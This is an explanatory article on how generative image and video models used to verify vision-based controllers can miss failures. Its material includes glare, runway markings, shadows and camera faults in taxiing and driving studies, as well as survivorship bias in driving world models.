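Total variation on raw pixels has the same problem as the divergences in GAN training. Real and generated images almost never coincide exactly, so *d* comes out at 1. But as Geng and colleagues point out, an image affects the run only through the controller's action, so comparing the distributions of actions is enough. The distance between the action distributions can never exceed the distance between the image distributions, because both use the same controller.

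The measurement then applies only to that controller. When Geng and colleagues greatly increased the weight on matching the controller's actions, the image errors grew to between 2.8 and 10.8 times their original size, while the simulated runs stayed close to the real ones. They conclude that such a generator fits the given controller rather than the camera. A developer who retrains the controller would have to measure *d* again. Either way, *d* will not account for glare if the recorded images used for comparison contain none.

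### When glare lasts for the whole run

Glare rarely comes and goes at random. On an evening drive into the sun, it may appear in every image of a 16-image run. If 1 per cent of real runs are like this and the generator never produces glare, the distance between real and generated runs is 0.01, however many images each run has. The bound of 0.15 would then be too pessimistic.

Lasting glare can also make a test far too optimistic. Suppose that on the road glare affects 1 per cent of runs and lasts for all 16 images of a run. A generator that draws a new latent code for each image can produce glare in exactly 1 per cent of its images, so each image has the right chance of glare. The distance between the real and generated distributions of whole runs is still about 0.15, because the generator almost never produces glare for 16 images in a row and often produces it for one. This matters if the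 controller recovers from a single bad image and leaves the road only after three in a row. At most 14 × 0.01³ of the generated runs, or 0.0014 per cent, contain three glare images in a row. On the road the figure is 1 per cent, about 700 times higher.

The T-step formula doesn't account for this if *d* compares images only by state, because it leaves out the effect of earlier images. After one real image with glare, the next is almost certain to have glare too, but the generator gives glare a 1 per cent chance. A tester would need to compare images given everything that has happened in the run so far, or draw the part of *z* that controls glare once per run.

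Akinwande and colleagues keep the lighting fixed within each run when they record their training images, but their proofs let the latent codes change freely at every step. Constant lighting is one such case, so the proofs cover lasting glare if the generator can produce it. They also have to cover light that jumps between extremes 20 times a second, so a verifier may fail to prove a controller safe because of runs that could never happen.

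### The assumption that every real image has a near match

Some proofs do claim to cover the real camera, on one condition. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* writes the camera as h(s, ω), where ω stands for everything in the surroundings that affects the image, and assumes

sup over s, ω of [ inf over z of ‖h(s, ω) − G(s, z)‖ ] ≤ ε

Here "inf" picks the latent code whose image comes closest to the real one, and "sup" takes the worst case over all states and surroundings.

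Given this, the verifier can compute with every image within ε of a generated one. If the computed set of states contains the car's true state, the computed set of images contains the real image, so the next computed set of states contains the next true state. By induction, the computed sets of states contain every real run, and if they stay clear of the unsafe region, the real car does too.

The guarantee is "semi-probabilistic" because it treats starting states and surroundings differently. The researchers sample N starting states, verify each against all latent codes, and count the number |V| that they can prove safe. With confidence 1 − δ, the share of all starting states that are safe is then at least

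|V|/N − √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

With their 2,000 states and δ = 0.05, the square-root term subtracts three percentage points, so the guarantee is 97 per cent even if every sampled state passes. They assume the worst case for the surroundings because the distribution of light, weather and texture is much harder to describe or sample than that of starting states, which can be estimated from real data.

A dead sensor column shows what one missing condition does to such a proof. In an 8 by 16 image with brightness from 0 to 1, a dead column reads 0. If every generated image has a brightness of 0.5 in that column, even the closest match is off by 0.5 in all eight pixels there. Measured by the largest pixel error, ε would then have to be at least 0.5. The verifier would have to let every pixel of every generated image vary by that much, so a mid-grey pixel could become anything from black to white and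 no useful proof would be possible. With a small ε the proof may succeed, but if the column can die during a run, the proof's assumption is false and it guarantees nothing about the real car, even in the clear images that the generator matches well.

The researchers tested their assumption on separate images from each of four settings, which were a flight simulator, a driving simulator, a model car in a miniature city and a simulated drone. For each image, they searched for the latent code that best reproduced it, and they reported the average squared error. This error fell rapidly as they increased the latent code from 2 numbers towards 64. The search may miss the best code, so the true errors may be lower than reported.

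But the assumption is about the worst image, which can have little effect on the average. In the example above, the dead column gives its image a mean squared error of about 0.016. If one test image in a thousand had such a column, the average would rise by about 0.000016. If all the test images came from working cameras, it wouldn't rise at all.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) proves a safety probability for a model built from data, then estimates how confident one can be that the deployed system matches the model. Such a check could reveal a broken assumption, but only after the new condition appears in deployment.

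### False alarms

Generators can also make controllers look worse than they are, as the Gemini Robotics Team's world model did. Poor images can cause this, because a controller may misjudge a distance in a smeared image that it would judge correctly in a sharp one. On the braking problem, Akinwande and colleagues found that the two GANs got the average brightness of the scene right but not its structure. The GANs scored 0.449 and 0.489 for structural similarity on held-out images, where 1 means identical structure, while their own generators scored 0.713 and 0.823.

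For the grey-image version of that problem, physics limits how many of the failures can be false alarms. Full braking slows the car by 7.93 metres per second every second, so from 30 metres per second it needs about 57 metres to stop. From some starting states the car therefore can't stop in time, whatever the camera shows, and more than 3,200 of the 10,000 cells contain such a state. Akinwande and colleagues found failures in 3,464 cells, so fewer than 300 of those depend on how the controller reads the images. Generated runs alone can't show how many of these are the controller's fault and how many are the generator's.

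A proof method can leave the safety of a cell undecided even with perfect images. When Cai and colleagues analysed one step at a time, they could not prove any braking cell safe, even those with a long distance and almost no speed. They proved 2,669 cells safe only by analysing three steps together. When they had the controller act 5 times a second instead of 20, the undecided share fell from 38.7 to 3.5 per cent, although the car drove slightly worse and simulations found 4.4 per cent more unsafe cells. The share of undecided cells is therefore a poor measure of danger. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, the model covered every real trajectory, but its possible transitions overlapped with the real ones by only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. Proofs with such a model must allow for many transitions that the system was never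 seen to make.

False alarms waste time and may push developers into making a controller needlessly conservative. But engineers can check them by recreating the state from the failed run in a physics-based simulator or on a test track and looking at the image that a camera records there. If the controller handles that image, they can dismiss the failure. They can't run this check on a failure that the generator never produced, because they have no failed run to recreate.

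The two errors can also cancel out. Suppose a generator never produces glare, but 1 per cent of its clear runs contain smeared images, and the controller fails in 20 per cent of those. The generated failure rate is 0.2 per cent, the same as on the road. A developer who compares only the totals would trust the generator. Retraining the controller to handle smeared images would then cut the generated rate to zero, but the car would still fail in one real run in 500.

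## What happened when a runway image generator collapsed?

The car that fails in glare is hypothetical, but a real generator failed to reproduce part of its training data in a taxiing study by Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso, Christopher Strong and Mykel Kochenderfer. They presented the study in 2021 and published a journal version in 2022. They set the collapsed generator aside and proved their result with another. The study describes a collapse and a way to detect one, but the collapse did not lead to a false verdict.

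### Ten thousand pictures of one runway

The researchers collected 10,000 images from a 200-metre stretch of a single runway in X-Plane, a flight simulator. They shrank each image from 200 by 360 colour pixels to the 8 by 16 grey pixels that the controller reads.

Distance and heading don't specify how far the aircraft has rolled down the runway, which determines whether a painted dash or a gap is in the camera's view. The aircraft rolls 5 metres between steering updates, so dashes move in and out of view during a run. The generator has to get this variation from the two numbers in its latent code.

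### Two ways to shrink a generator

The original generator was a DCGAN, a type of GAN whose layers enlarge a small grid of numbers into an image step by step. Akinwande and colleagues, who retrained it from the published code, report that it has 2.76 million parameters, which is a lot for a verifier to handle. Most units in such a network are ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. If a unit's input keeps the same sign over a whole block of states, the verifier can treat the unit as a straight line without losing precision. Otherwise, it must split the problem into cases or accept a looser bound. A larger network has more of these units, and the verifier must handle them again for every block.

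Katz and colleagues therefore replaced the DCGAN with a fully connected network of about 232,000 parameters, a twelfth of the size, and tried two ways of training it.

One way was adversarial. The small network replaced the DCGAN as the generator and learned to produce images that a discriminator would classify as real. The trained network seemed to draw only the stretches between dashes. The other way was supervised. The small network learned to reproduce the DCGAN's image for the same state and latent code. This copy did not collapse, and the researchers used it for the proof.

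An image of a gap is a realistic runway image, so the discriminator probably didn't penalize the small network much for leaving out the dashes. In supervised training, by contrast, each latent code has its own target. If the DCGAN draws a dash for a particular code and the copy draws a gap, the loss penalizes the copy for the missing dash, however realistic its gap looks.

If the DCGAN had dropped the dashes, the copy distilled from it would have dropped them too. One collapsed network also doesn't show how often adversarial training collapses at this size, since another random start might have kept the dashes.

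Ordinary measures of image quality can miss this kind of loss. Akinwande and colleagues scored their retrained DCGAN at 0.855 for structural similarity to held-out images and the small copy at 0.849, so shrinking seems to have reduced quality very little. (The copy had a slight advantage because the DCGAN it was copied from had trained on all 10,000 images, including the ones used for scoring.) But they set both latent numbers to zero for every image, so each generator produced one picture per state. The scores measure the quality of that picture, not whether other latent codes would have produced a dash.

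### Looking for the nearest image

Comparing samples by eye can reveal the loss of something as common as a centreline dash. It is a poor way to find out whether a generator has lost something that appears in one image in a thousand. Katz and colleagues used a measure of recall, which starts from the real images and asks how closely the generator can reproduce each one:

1. Take one of the training images.
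2. Solve for the inputs that make the generator's image as close to it as possible.
3. Record the remaining distance between the two images.
4. Repeat this for the other training images and plot the distribution of the distances.

The resulting curve gives the share of training images that the generator can match to within each distance *d*:

recall(d) = share of training images x for which min ‖x − G(s, z)‖ ≤ d

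The minimum matters because a random sample might miss the right latent code even when one exists. A ReLU network can be written exactly as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with some yes-or-no variables. For a small generator, a solver can therefore in principle find the true nearest image, which a gradient-based search might miss.

Suppose, for illustration, that six in ten training images show part of a dash, and that the dash makes four of the 128 pixels brighter by 0.5. A generator that always draws a gap is then at least √(4 × 0.25) = 1 away from each of those images. Even if it reproduces the rest of the runway perfectly, its recall stays at 40 per cent for every distance below 1 and then jumps. A generator that kept the dashes would match nearly all the images at a much smaller distance. The flat part of the recall curve shows the collapse, and the images matched only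 beyond it contain what the generator dropped.

*Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis* (Katz, 2023), the slides for a thesis defence, plots recall curves for a current and a previous version of the generator on the same axes, with deviations up to 2.5. Testers can therefore use the measure to compare generators, but it gives a whole curve, and they still have to decide how much deviation is acceptable. Pixel distance doesn't settle that, because a deviation of 1 spread thinly over the grass may leave the steering unchanged, while the same deviation concentrated in the centreline could turn the aircraft.

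Recall also ignores how often the generator produces a match, so it suits formal verification better than random sampling.

The bigger weakness is the choice of real images. Katz's slides describe validating the generator "using a recall metric on the training data". The large generator had learned from those same images, which all came from 200 metres of one simulated runway, so high recall means only that it kept what the dataset contained. Even within that dataset, recall barely drops when the generator misses rare features. If ten of the 10,000 images have a skid mark, missing all ten lowers the curve by only 0.1 percentage points, so a tester would do better to look at the worst-matched images than at the curve.

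### A smaller range of latent codes

Katz and colleagues trained the generator on latent values between −1 and 1, but their proof covered only values between −0.8 and 0.8. Researchers usually narrow the range this way to get more realistic images and tighter bounds.

The cut still removes images. With two latent numbers, the smaller square has 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the original area, so the proof leaves out 36 per cent of the codes used in training. Most of the images those codes produce may closely resemble images from the smaller square, but a tester would have to measure recall over that square to find out.

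### What the proof established

The proof divides the states into a 128 by 128 grid, or 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier bounds the steering angle. The next heading rises with both the current heading and the steering angle, so their highest values give its upper limit and their lowest values give its lower limit. The proof treats every cell that overlaps the resulting box as reachable. Repeating this from all the cells reached so far gives a set that contains every possible run.

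This set started with distances up to 10 metres and headings up to 10 degrees either way, shrank towards the centreline and stopped changing after 16 seconds. The final set holds for all later times, so the aircraft in the model stays near the centreline indefinitely. Cai and colleagues repeated the method as a baseline and reported 22 seconds instead of 16, with 661 cells in the final set. Their own analysis, which follows two steps at once, narrowed the set to 240 cells.

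Katz and colleagues also worked out from which cells the aircraft is sure to stay on the runway. Some cells can't qualify, because the runway ends 10 metres from the centreline, and an aircraft 9.9 metres out and pointing 10 degrees outwards rolls almost 40 centimetres further out before it straightens, even if the network reads the image perfectly. In the slides, Katz marks the remaining cells "potentially unsafe", because the method can't distinguish a cell that leads off the runway from one whose bounds are too loose.

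This proof is a real achievement for a controller that works from images, but "indefinitely" may not hold on the real runway. At 5 metres a second, the aircraft leaves a 200-metre stretch after 40 seconds at most. The state doesn't include position along the runway, so the model keeps producing images like those from the original stretch, while a camera would record the paint and tyre marks farther down. If those marks look different, the proof doesn't cover them.

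Images outside the generator's range can make this controller fail. *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox that estimates probabilities from samples, tested the same aircraft and steering law on the same runway, 04 at Grant County International Airport, with random noise added to every pixel of the shrunken image. The aircraft started 5 metres off the centreline with a heading of 10 degrees. After 100 metres, it was less than 90 per cent likely to be within 1 metre of the centreline. Katz and colleagues proved a different property for images without such noise, so the two results don't conflict, but a tester can't apply their result to a noisy camera.

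Whether a proof succeeds also depends partly on the verification method. When Cai and colleagues doubled the height and width of the cells, the baseline could no longer prove that the aircraft stayed on the runway. It also failed for a controller with less training. Their two-step analysis proved both cases safe, so the baseline had failed only because its bounds were too wide. Wide bounds make a collapsed generator tempting, because it draws fewer images for the verifier to bound. If developers kept trying generators until a proof went through, they could end up with one that passed because it had stopped drawing the runway's dashes.

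### The experiment that would show a false verdict

Katz and colleagues never verified the controller with the collapsed network, so nobody knows what the result would have been. It might even have been worse for the controller. An image between dashes may give the controller less information about where the centreline is. If so, the collapsed generator kept the difficult images and dropped the easy ones. Collapse produces false confidence only if the lost images are the ones that make the controller fail.

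To find out, a researcher would verify the same controller with the collapsed network and again with the copy, using the same grid, verifier and latent range. Cells that the verifier proves safe with the collapsed network but not with the copy would only be candidates for false verdicts, because the copy's wider variety also loosens the bounds. The researcher would then start the aircraft from those cells in X-Plane, at many positions along the runway, and check whether it ever leaves the runway. If it did, the safe verdict for that cell would be false, and if it left only when a dash was in view, the collapse would be the likely cause.

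This experiment could easily find nothing with the original controller, which steers well on both kinds of image as far as the proof with the copy shows. A better test would use a controller with a known weakness, such as one trained only on images between dashes. A real team could easily give its controller and generator the same gap by training both on the same recordings. If the controller left the runway in X-Plane but the verifier passed it with the collapsed generator, the experiment would show that collapse can hide a failure. Measuring how often this happens in practice would take many controllers and generators.

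Later work on the taxiing task doesn't seem to have tried this. Cai and colleagues reused the copy, with the same latent range, and compared ways of verifying it. Akinwande and colleagues compared generators on this task, but only on image quality. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* compares methods for training the controller. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) studies a larger taxiing network that reads full colour images. It uses a probabilistic model of the network's estimates, whereas Katz and colleagues used a generator.

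The closest comparison of verdicts is on the braking task, where Akinwande and colleagues found failures in 3,464 cells with a grey-image GAN and 3,498 with their own colour generator. The perception network also changed, so the 34 extra cells can't be attributed to either change alone. Geng and colleagues changed the generator while keeping the controller fixed, on braking and three simple control tasks, but neither of their generators was known to have collapsed.

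The missing experiment would take fairly little compute. Cai and colleagues needed about 51 machine-hours to verify the taxiing task with their one-step method, so verifying it with two generators would take roughly 100. The 10,000 images and the small copy are public, but the DCGAN's weights are not, so a researcher would probably first have to train a new adversarial network and check that it had collapsed.

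## Which controller failures do lighting, markings and sensor faults cause?

Researchers can find out which missing images would hide a failure by testing the controller in a simulator that computes each image from geometry and light, instead of using the generator. They can then change the time of day, the weather or the runway markings and watch what the aircraft does.

### Four thousand runs at different hours

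In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing developed for a US defence research programme. Like the controller that Katz and colleagues verified, TaxiNet estimates distance and heading from a camera on the right wing, and a short formula converts these estimates into steering commands. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

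Boeing gave the testers the network without describing its training images, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps in those images. They later learned the training settings, trained their own version and repeated every experiment. The published numbers come from the repeated experiments.

Each run lasted 30 seconds in X-Plane and started at a random point up to 2,000 metres down the runway and up to 8 metres either side of the centreline, with the aircraft pointing up to 30 degrees away from the centreline's direction. The time of day was chosen uniformly between 6 am and 6 pm. Two thirds of the runs had no rain and one of six equally likely cloud types, from clear to stormy. The rest had rain of varying strength and matching clouds. A run passed if the aircraft came within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stayed there.

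Of more than 4,000 runs, 55.2 per cent passed, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1 per cent. When the researchers repeated the failed runs with the true distance and heading in place of the network's estimates, every run passed, so the failures came from the network's errors in estimating these values from the images.

These rates depend on how the researchers sampled the conditions. Few real aircraft start taxiing 8 metres off the centreline and pointing 30 degrees away from it, and the six cloud types are not equally common in dry weather. The figures allow comparisons between conditions, but they don't estimate how often TaxiNet would fail at an airport.

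Almost all the late-morning runs passed, while early-morning runs consistently failed, which Fremont and colleagues attribute to dim light. At 8 am the network did much worse under dark stratus cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did much better under the cloud. They plotted the median margin by which runs kept or broke the rule, not the percentage of runs that failed at each hour.

Lighting changes only how the runway looks, and a recording contains a particular kind of light only if someone recorded at the right time. If a team collected all its images on fine late mornings, the original TaxiNet would pass almost every run in a generator that reproduced those images perfectly, with no mode collapse.

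### The aircraft's own shadow

TaxiNet's poor results at 2 pm under a clear sky were a surprise, because the runway was bright and TaxiNet did very well at noon. The researchers compared images from different hours and noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Cloud makes the shadow much fainter.

To test this explanation, they fixed the starting position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day. They ran the test with X-Plane's shadows switched on and then with them switched off. With shadows, performance fluctuated strongly through the afternoon, and without them the fluctuations disappeared. Only the shadows differed between the two sets of runs, so this is better evidence that shadows caused the fluctuations than the comparison of hours and clouds.

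Recordings from clear afternoons would include the shadow, but a generator that averages all the recordings for a state would draw it too faintly. A controller that fails on the real shadow might handle the faint one.

The researchers then trained new networks on images from the full range of hours, weather and positions, with training sets the same size as the original:

| Training images | Runs that passed | Runs that left the runway |
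|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random draws from all conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread draws from all conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images from the runway's start and an intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

With random or evenly spread draws, performance became consistent through the day and for every cloud type. The training sets were no larger than before, so the improvement probably came from their wider range of conditions. This suggests that the original network failed in conditions that were missing or rare in its training images.

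The original TaxiNet, with its known weaknesses, would therefore suit the missing experiment with a collapsed generator.

### When the markings disappear

TaxiNet behaved much the same along most of the runway, but it veered off completely in runs that started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres. The median run there exceeded the 1.5-metre limit by roughly 30 metres. The airport map shows another runway crossing at about 1,450 metres, and the simulated images show neither the centreline nor the edge markings there.

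An intersection changes what is in the scene, and a recording includes it only if the aircraft passes it. Katz and colleagues trained their generator on 200 metres of one runway. A randomly placed stretch of that length, within the 2,000 metres that Fremont and colleagues tested, would overlap the troublesome 150 metres about one time in five.

Training on more images of the intersection did not solve the problem. In the last row of the table, half the training images came from positions between 1,200 and 1,600 metres. The aircraft then rarely left the runway near the intersection, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline, and the network did worse than the other retrained networks over the rest of the runway. A generator trained on the same images could reproduce the intersection and so reveal the weakness, because a condition can be common enough in the recordings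 for a generator to reproduce and still be too hard for the controller.

The researchers also initially included a tyre mark on the runway, whose position and appearance they could vary, but dropped it after finding that its effect on TaxiNet was negligible. A generator that leaves out tyre marks would therefore hide little about this controller.

### A side strip in place of the centreline

A runway marking that should be harmless can make a controller fail from a few starting positions. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, found such a marking on runway 04 at Grant County International Airport, using the X-Plane simulator and the same steering gains as Katz and colleagues. They found the controller's action for the simulated image at each point on a grid of states. They then worked backwards from the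 runway's edges to compute the backward reachable tube, which is the set of starting states from which the controller eventually takes the aircraft off the runway.

The grid had 101 values each for distance from the centreline, heading and position along 150 metres of runway, which gave about a million images. The researchers also computed the tube for an ideal network that always estimates the state correctly. Even that network fails from some starting states, because the aircraft is too close to the edge and pointing outwards. Any other state in the real controller's tube is there because of a perception failure.

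110 metres down the runway, the real controller's tube was unusually large for an aircraft that started to the right of the centreline and pointed away from it. Chakraborty and Bansal replayed a run from one of these states. The network misidentified a painted strip at the side of the runway as the centreline, and the aircraft steered towards it and off the runway. When they covered the strip in the images with a patch the colour of the runway, the aircraft completed its taxi from the same start.

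The steering formula explains the direction of the error. Suppose the aircraft is 6 metres right of the centreline, pointing straight ahead, and the strip is 3 metres farther right. With a correct estimate of 6 metres, the formula gives a steering angle of −4.4 degrees, which turns the aircraft back. If the network measures from the strip instead, it estimates −3 metres and the formula gives +2.2 degrees, which turns the aircraft outwards. The strip stays in view as the aircraft moves, so the error can continue.

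Random testing rarely finds this failure, even with a simulator that draws the strip correctly. Chakraborty and Bansal needed an average of 145 random simulations to find it once. At that rate, 100 random runs have about an even chance of missing it. Their tube took about 6.5 hours to compute, while simulating a run from every grid point would take an estimated 67.5 days.

An ordinary recording of this stretch would show the strip in only a few images. In Katz and colleagues' generator, the strip would depend on the latent code, as the dashes do, and a small generator could omit it just as easily.

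### Why night was sometimes safer

Chakraborty and Bansal computed the tube again for 9 pm. At 110 metres it was smaller than in the morning, because the strip was too dark for the network to mistake it for the centreline. To check this, they blended the brightly lit strip from the morning image into a night image in varying proportions, leaving the rest of the night image unchanged. The error in the network's distance estimate fell as the strip became darker.

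At 190 metres, near the left edge, the controller instead failed at night. The network could not see the centreline clearly, and the aircraft left the runway from a state it handled well in the morning.

| Start of the run | Morning | Night |
|---|---|---|
| 110 metres, right side | Leaves the runway | Completes the taxi |
| 190 metres, left side | Completes the taxi | Leaves the runway |

A tester who checks conditions one at a time could miss both failures. Suppose a dataset has night images from 110 metres and morning images from 190 metres. It covers both times and both places, but neither of the combinations that fail. A failure could appear only if a generator trained on this dataset produced morning images at 110 metres or night images at 190 metres.

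Appearance also affected a second system, a wheeled robot that crossed simulated offices using a camera. In one hallway, its network chose a point inside a wall as the next destination, and the robot crashed. When the researchers recoloured the wall to match another, the network chose a point near the floor instead. The network also directed the robot into a glass door, through which it could see the floor beyond. A generator could hide the first crash if it produced a narrow range of wall colours, and would hide the second if it never drew glass doors.

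### The same condition with another network

The studies disagree about shadows and clouds. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, replaced the grid with a neural network that approximates the tube and takes the hour and the cloud cover as extra inputs. They studied five runways in the morning, evening and night, under clear and overcast skies. On the Grant County runway, they found the same trouble with the side strip and the same mixed effects of night, but neither the aircraft's evening shadow nor cloud made a significant difference.

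They credit a filter that averages neighbouring pixels before the image reaches the network. The filter keeps distinct features such as the markings but evens out colour changes, so clear and overcast images look alike after they are shrunk.

Other explanations are possible. Fremont and colleagues saw performance rise and fall as the shadow moved across the image, so a test at a single evening time might happen to place the shadow where it does no harm. They also tested six cloud types, including dark stratus, while the later study compared clear and overcast skies. A list of dangerous conditions for one controller may therefore be a poor guide to another, and testers would need to repeat the search after retraining.

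These results don't show that the published runway guarantee was false. Fremont and colleagues tested a different network, trained with Boeing's settings. Chakraborty and Bansal refer to Katz and colleagues for their network's training details, so it may be closely related to the verified network, or even the same one. But they compared their tube with that of an ideal network, not with the cells that Katz and colleagues had proved safe. The state from which the side strip led the aircraft off course may be one that the proof left undecided, and in any case the proof covers only images from the generator.

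### Glare, fog and dust on the road

In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) responds to poor visibility from conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. FSD, which a driver must supervise, relies on cameras alone to detect the road ahead. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes, including one in which the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

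NHTSA's update, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), counts nine crashes. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD did not detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. In some of them, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis in March 2026 and also listed six recent incidents that may be related (NHTSA, 2026). The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), which described the inquiry as still active in October.

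NHTSA has not established a defect. In July it sent Tesla a long list of questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. Tesla's analysis suggests that a later update to the system that detects poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also said that a new way of processing camera signals, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the loss of performance in glare. In March NHTSA did not know which cars had it.

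Crash reports are weaker evidence than the shadow test. Nobody can rerun the same crash without the glare, and a crash count gives no failure rate without the distance driven in glare. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by visibility. NHTSA also believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. The crashes show that these conditions deserve testing, but not how much more often the system fails in them.

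The letter also asks for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear light, fog, smoke and glare. Those figures would help a tester judge how severe a generator's glare must be. The car in the braking problem needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. If its camera detects a stationary vehicle at 60 metres, it stops just in time. At 50 metres, even if it brakes fully at once, it hits the vehicle at about 10 metres per second, and at 40 metres it hits at about 16. If a generator's glare cut the detection distance only to 60 metres, tests would show no crashes, however often the glare appeared.

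Fog, dust and glare all change how a scene looks, but part of glare's effect arises inside the camera, because a pixel cannot record more than its maximum brightness. Suppose a camera records the road at 0.3 and a lane marking at 0.6, on a scale that stops at 1. If stray sunlight adds 0.5 to both, the camera records the road at 0.8 and the marking at 1, so the marking is still visible. If it adds 0.7, the camera records both at 1 and the marking is no longer visible.

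Ordinary driving recordings contain some fog and glare, but a share of one image in a hundred doesn't measure how many of those images are bad enough to hide a car. NHTSA asks Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the data used to train, validate and test the system that detects poor visibility. A tester could usefully ask the same question about a generator's training data.

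### Faults in the camera

The taxiing studies varied the lighting and the scene but did not simulate camera faults. There is less evidence on sensor faults, so the effects below come from calculations rather than tests.

Take a camera that someone has knocked one degree out of line. Suppose the network reads the turned view as one extra degree of heading error and still estimates the distance correctly. The steering formula then gives zero when

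0.74 p + 0.44 (θ + 1) = 0

Once the aircraft runs parallel to the centreline, θ is 0, so *p* is about −0.6 metres and the aircraft would settle about 60 centimetres to one side. With the camera about 2.5 degrees out of line, it would settle 1.5 metres off, which is Boeing's limit for TaxiNet. If every training image came from a correctly mounted camera, a generator would be unlikely to produce this view, and the proof would show the aircraft close to the centreline.

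A dead column of camera pixels may matter less than it did in the earlier example, where it wiped out one of the 16 columns that the taxiing controller reads. The camera image is 360 pixels wide, so each of those 16 columns combines about 22 camera columns. If the filter takes a plain average, one dead camera column lowers a brightness of 0.5 by only about 0.02. About 22 neighbouring camera columns would have to fail to black out one of the controller's columns. A network that reads the full image doesn't get the protection of this averaging.

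The same averaging reduces noise. The *SAVER* test of the taxiing aircraft added its noise to the shrunken image. Each pixel in that image averages about 560 camera pixels, so noise added at the camera would have shrunk by a factor of about 24 if it were independent between pixels. A tester therefore has to decide where in the image-processing chain a fault occurs, and cannot add one at the camera if the generator produces only shrunken images.

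Dirt on a lens is harder to average away, because it covers many neighbouring pixels and stays in place while the scene moves. It also happens in ordinary use. Tesla's release notes for a December 2024 update, cited in NHTSA's letter, mention better handling of blocked cameras through cleaning. Recordings from cars on the road therefore probably include some images from dirty lenses, unless the developers discard them as bad data before training the generator.

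## Do video world models also leave out failures?

Shadows, missing markings and dirty lenses change how a scene looks, but a video world model can also leave out events. For example, if a car ahead stops and the controller under test fails to brake, the world model might show the stopped car pulling away. The run would then end safely and the controller would pass, and every frame may still look realistic.

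### Why recorded drives end safely

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a preprint from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, traces this problem to the training recordings. Driving datasets contain dangerous moments but almost no collisions, because crashes are rare and the drivers of the recording cars usually brake or swerve in time. The researchers call this survivorship bias, because the model learns what follows danger almost entirely from cases that ended safely.

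Suppose the cars recording the training data meet 1,000 vehicles that cut in sharply, and their drivers avoid a crash 999 times. A model that copies these data perfectly will predict a safe outcome for 99.9 per cent of such cut-ins. That is correct for those drivers, but it may be badly wrong for a controller that brakes a second later than they did.

In principle, the model's action input should prevent this error. That input is the car's planned path, and the model should predict a crash if the path runs into another vehicle. But the recordings contain almost no such paths, so the model has had little chance to learn what happens when a car follows one.

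### Half a second before a crash

The researchers measured the bias on 100 dashcam clips from MM-AU, a collection of real accident videos. In every clip, the car carrying the camera has a collision. The researchers started predictions about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before impact. Each model received one camera frame and the car's real path, but no information about how other road users would move, and then generated 25 frames.

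One study compared two released driving models, Vista and GEM, with its "neutral world model", whose training also included accident videos. Vista and GEM predicted more collisions as the starting point moved closer to impact, but still very few. The table gives the share of generated videos that show a collision when generation starts half a second before a real crash and when it starts in ordinary driving.

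| Model | Real crash 0.5 seconds away (100 scenes) | Ordinary driving in MM-AU (50 clips) | Ordinary driving in nuScenes (100 clips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% | 1% or less |
| GEM | 12% | 2% | 1% or less |
| Neutral world model | 86% | 8% | 1% or less |

With 100 scenes, the 95 per cent interval is about 5 to 16 per cent for Vista and 78 to 91 per cent for the neutral model, so chance cannot explain the difference. The difficulty of predicting distant events doesn't explain it either, since the conflict is usually visible half a second before impact.

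The researchers sorted the missing collisions at half a second into four groups. Most often, the car with the camera left the path it had been given, for example by slowing down or stopping. In another common group, the gap between the vehicles never closed, because they moved at the same speed or the video froze or broke down. These two groups made up nearly two thirds of the 100 scenes for both Vista and GEM. In the rest, the other road user changed course or speed, or disappeared. In one clip, a van crosses in front of the car and the two collide. In Vista's video the van vanishes, and in GEM's the car stops.

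The first group is especially troubling for controller testing. If the controller mistakenly orders the car to keep going but the video shows it stopping, the tester records a safe run because of a stop the controller never ordered.

To label all these outcomes, people watched the complete clips in random order, without knowing which model had made each one, and marked whether it showed a collision. This is more reliable than labelling with another network, though a labeller might still recognise a model by its visual style. The labels count a frozen or degraded video as having no collision, so some of the missing crashes may come from poor video quality rather than a learned bias towards safe endings.

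The comparison also favours the neutral model because its developers trained it on other videos from the same accident collection. Vista and GEM may have done worse partly because the dashcam footage differed from their training data. A fairer test would change only the training data of a single model, and the work on steering described below comes close to that.

### What training on accidents changed

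The neutral model starts from Stable Video Diffusion, a general video generator. The researchers trained it on 7,700 clips of ordinary driving from nuScenes and 7,939 clips from MM-AU, of which 6,194 show a crash. The usual loss weights every part of the image equally, but a car about to hit the camera may fill only a small part of the frame, so the researchers added extra weight to the areas showing other road users.

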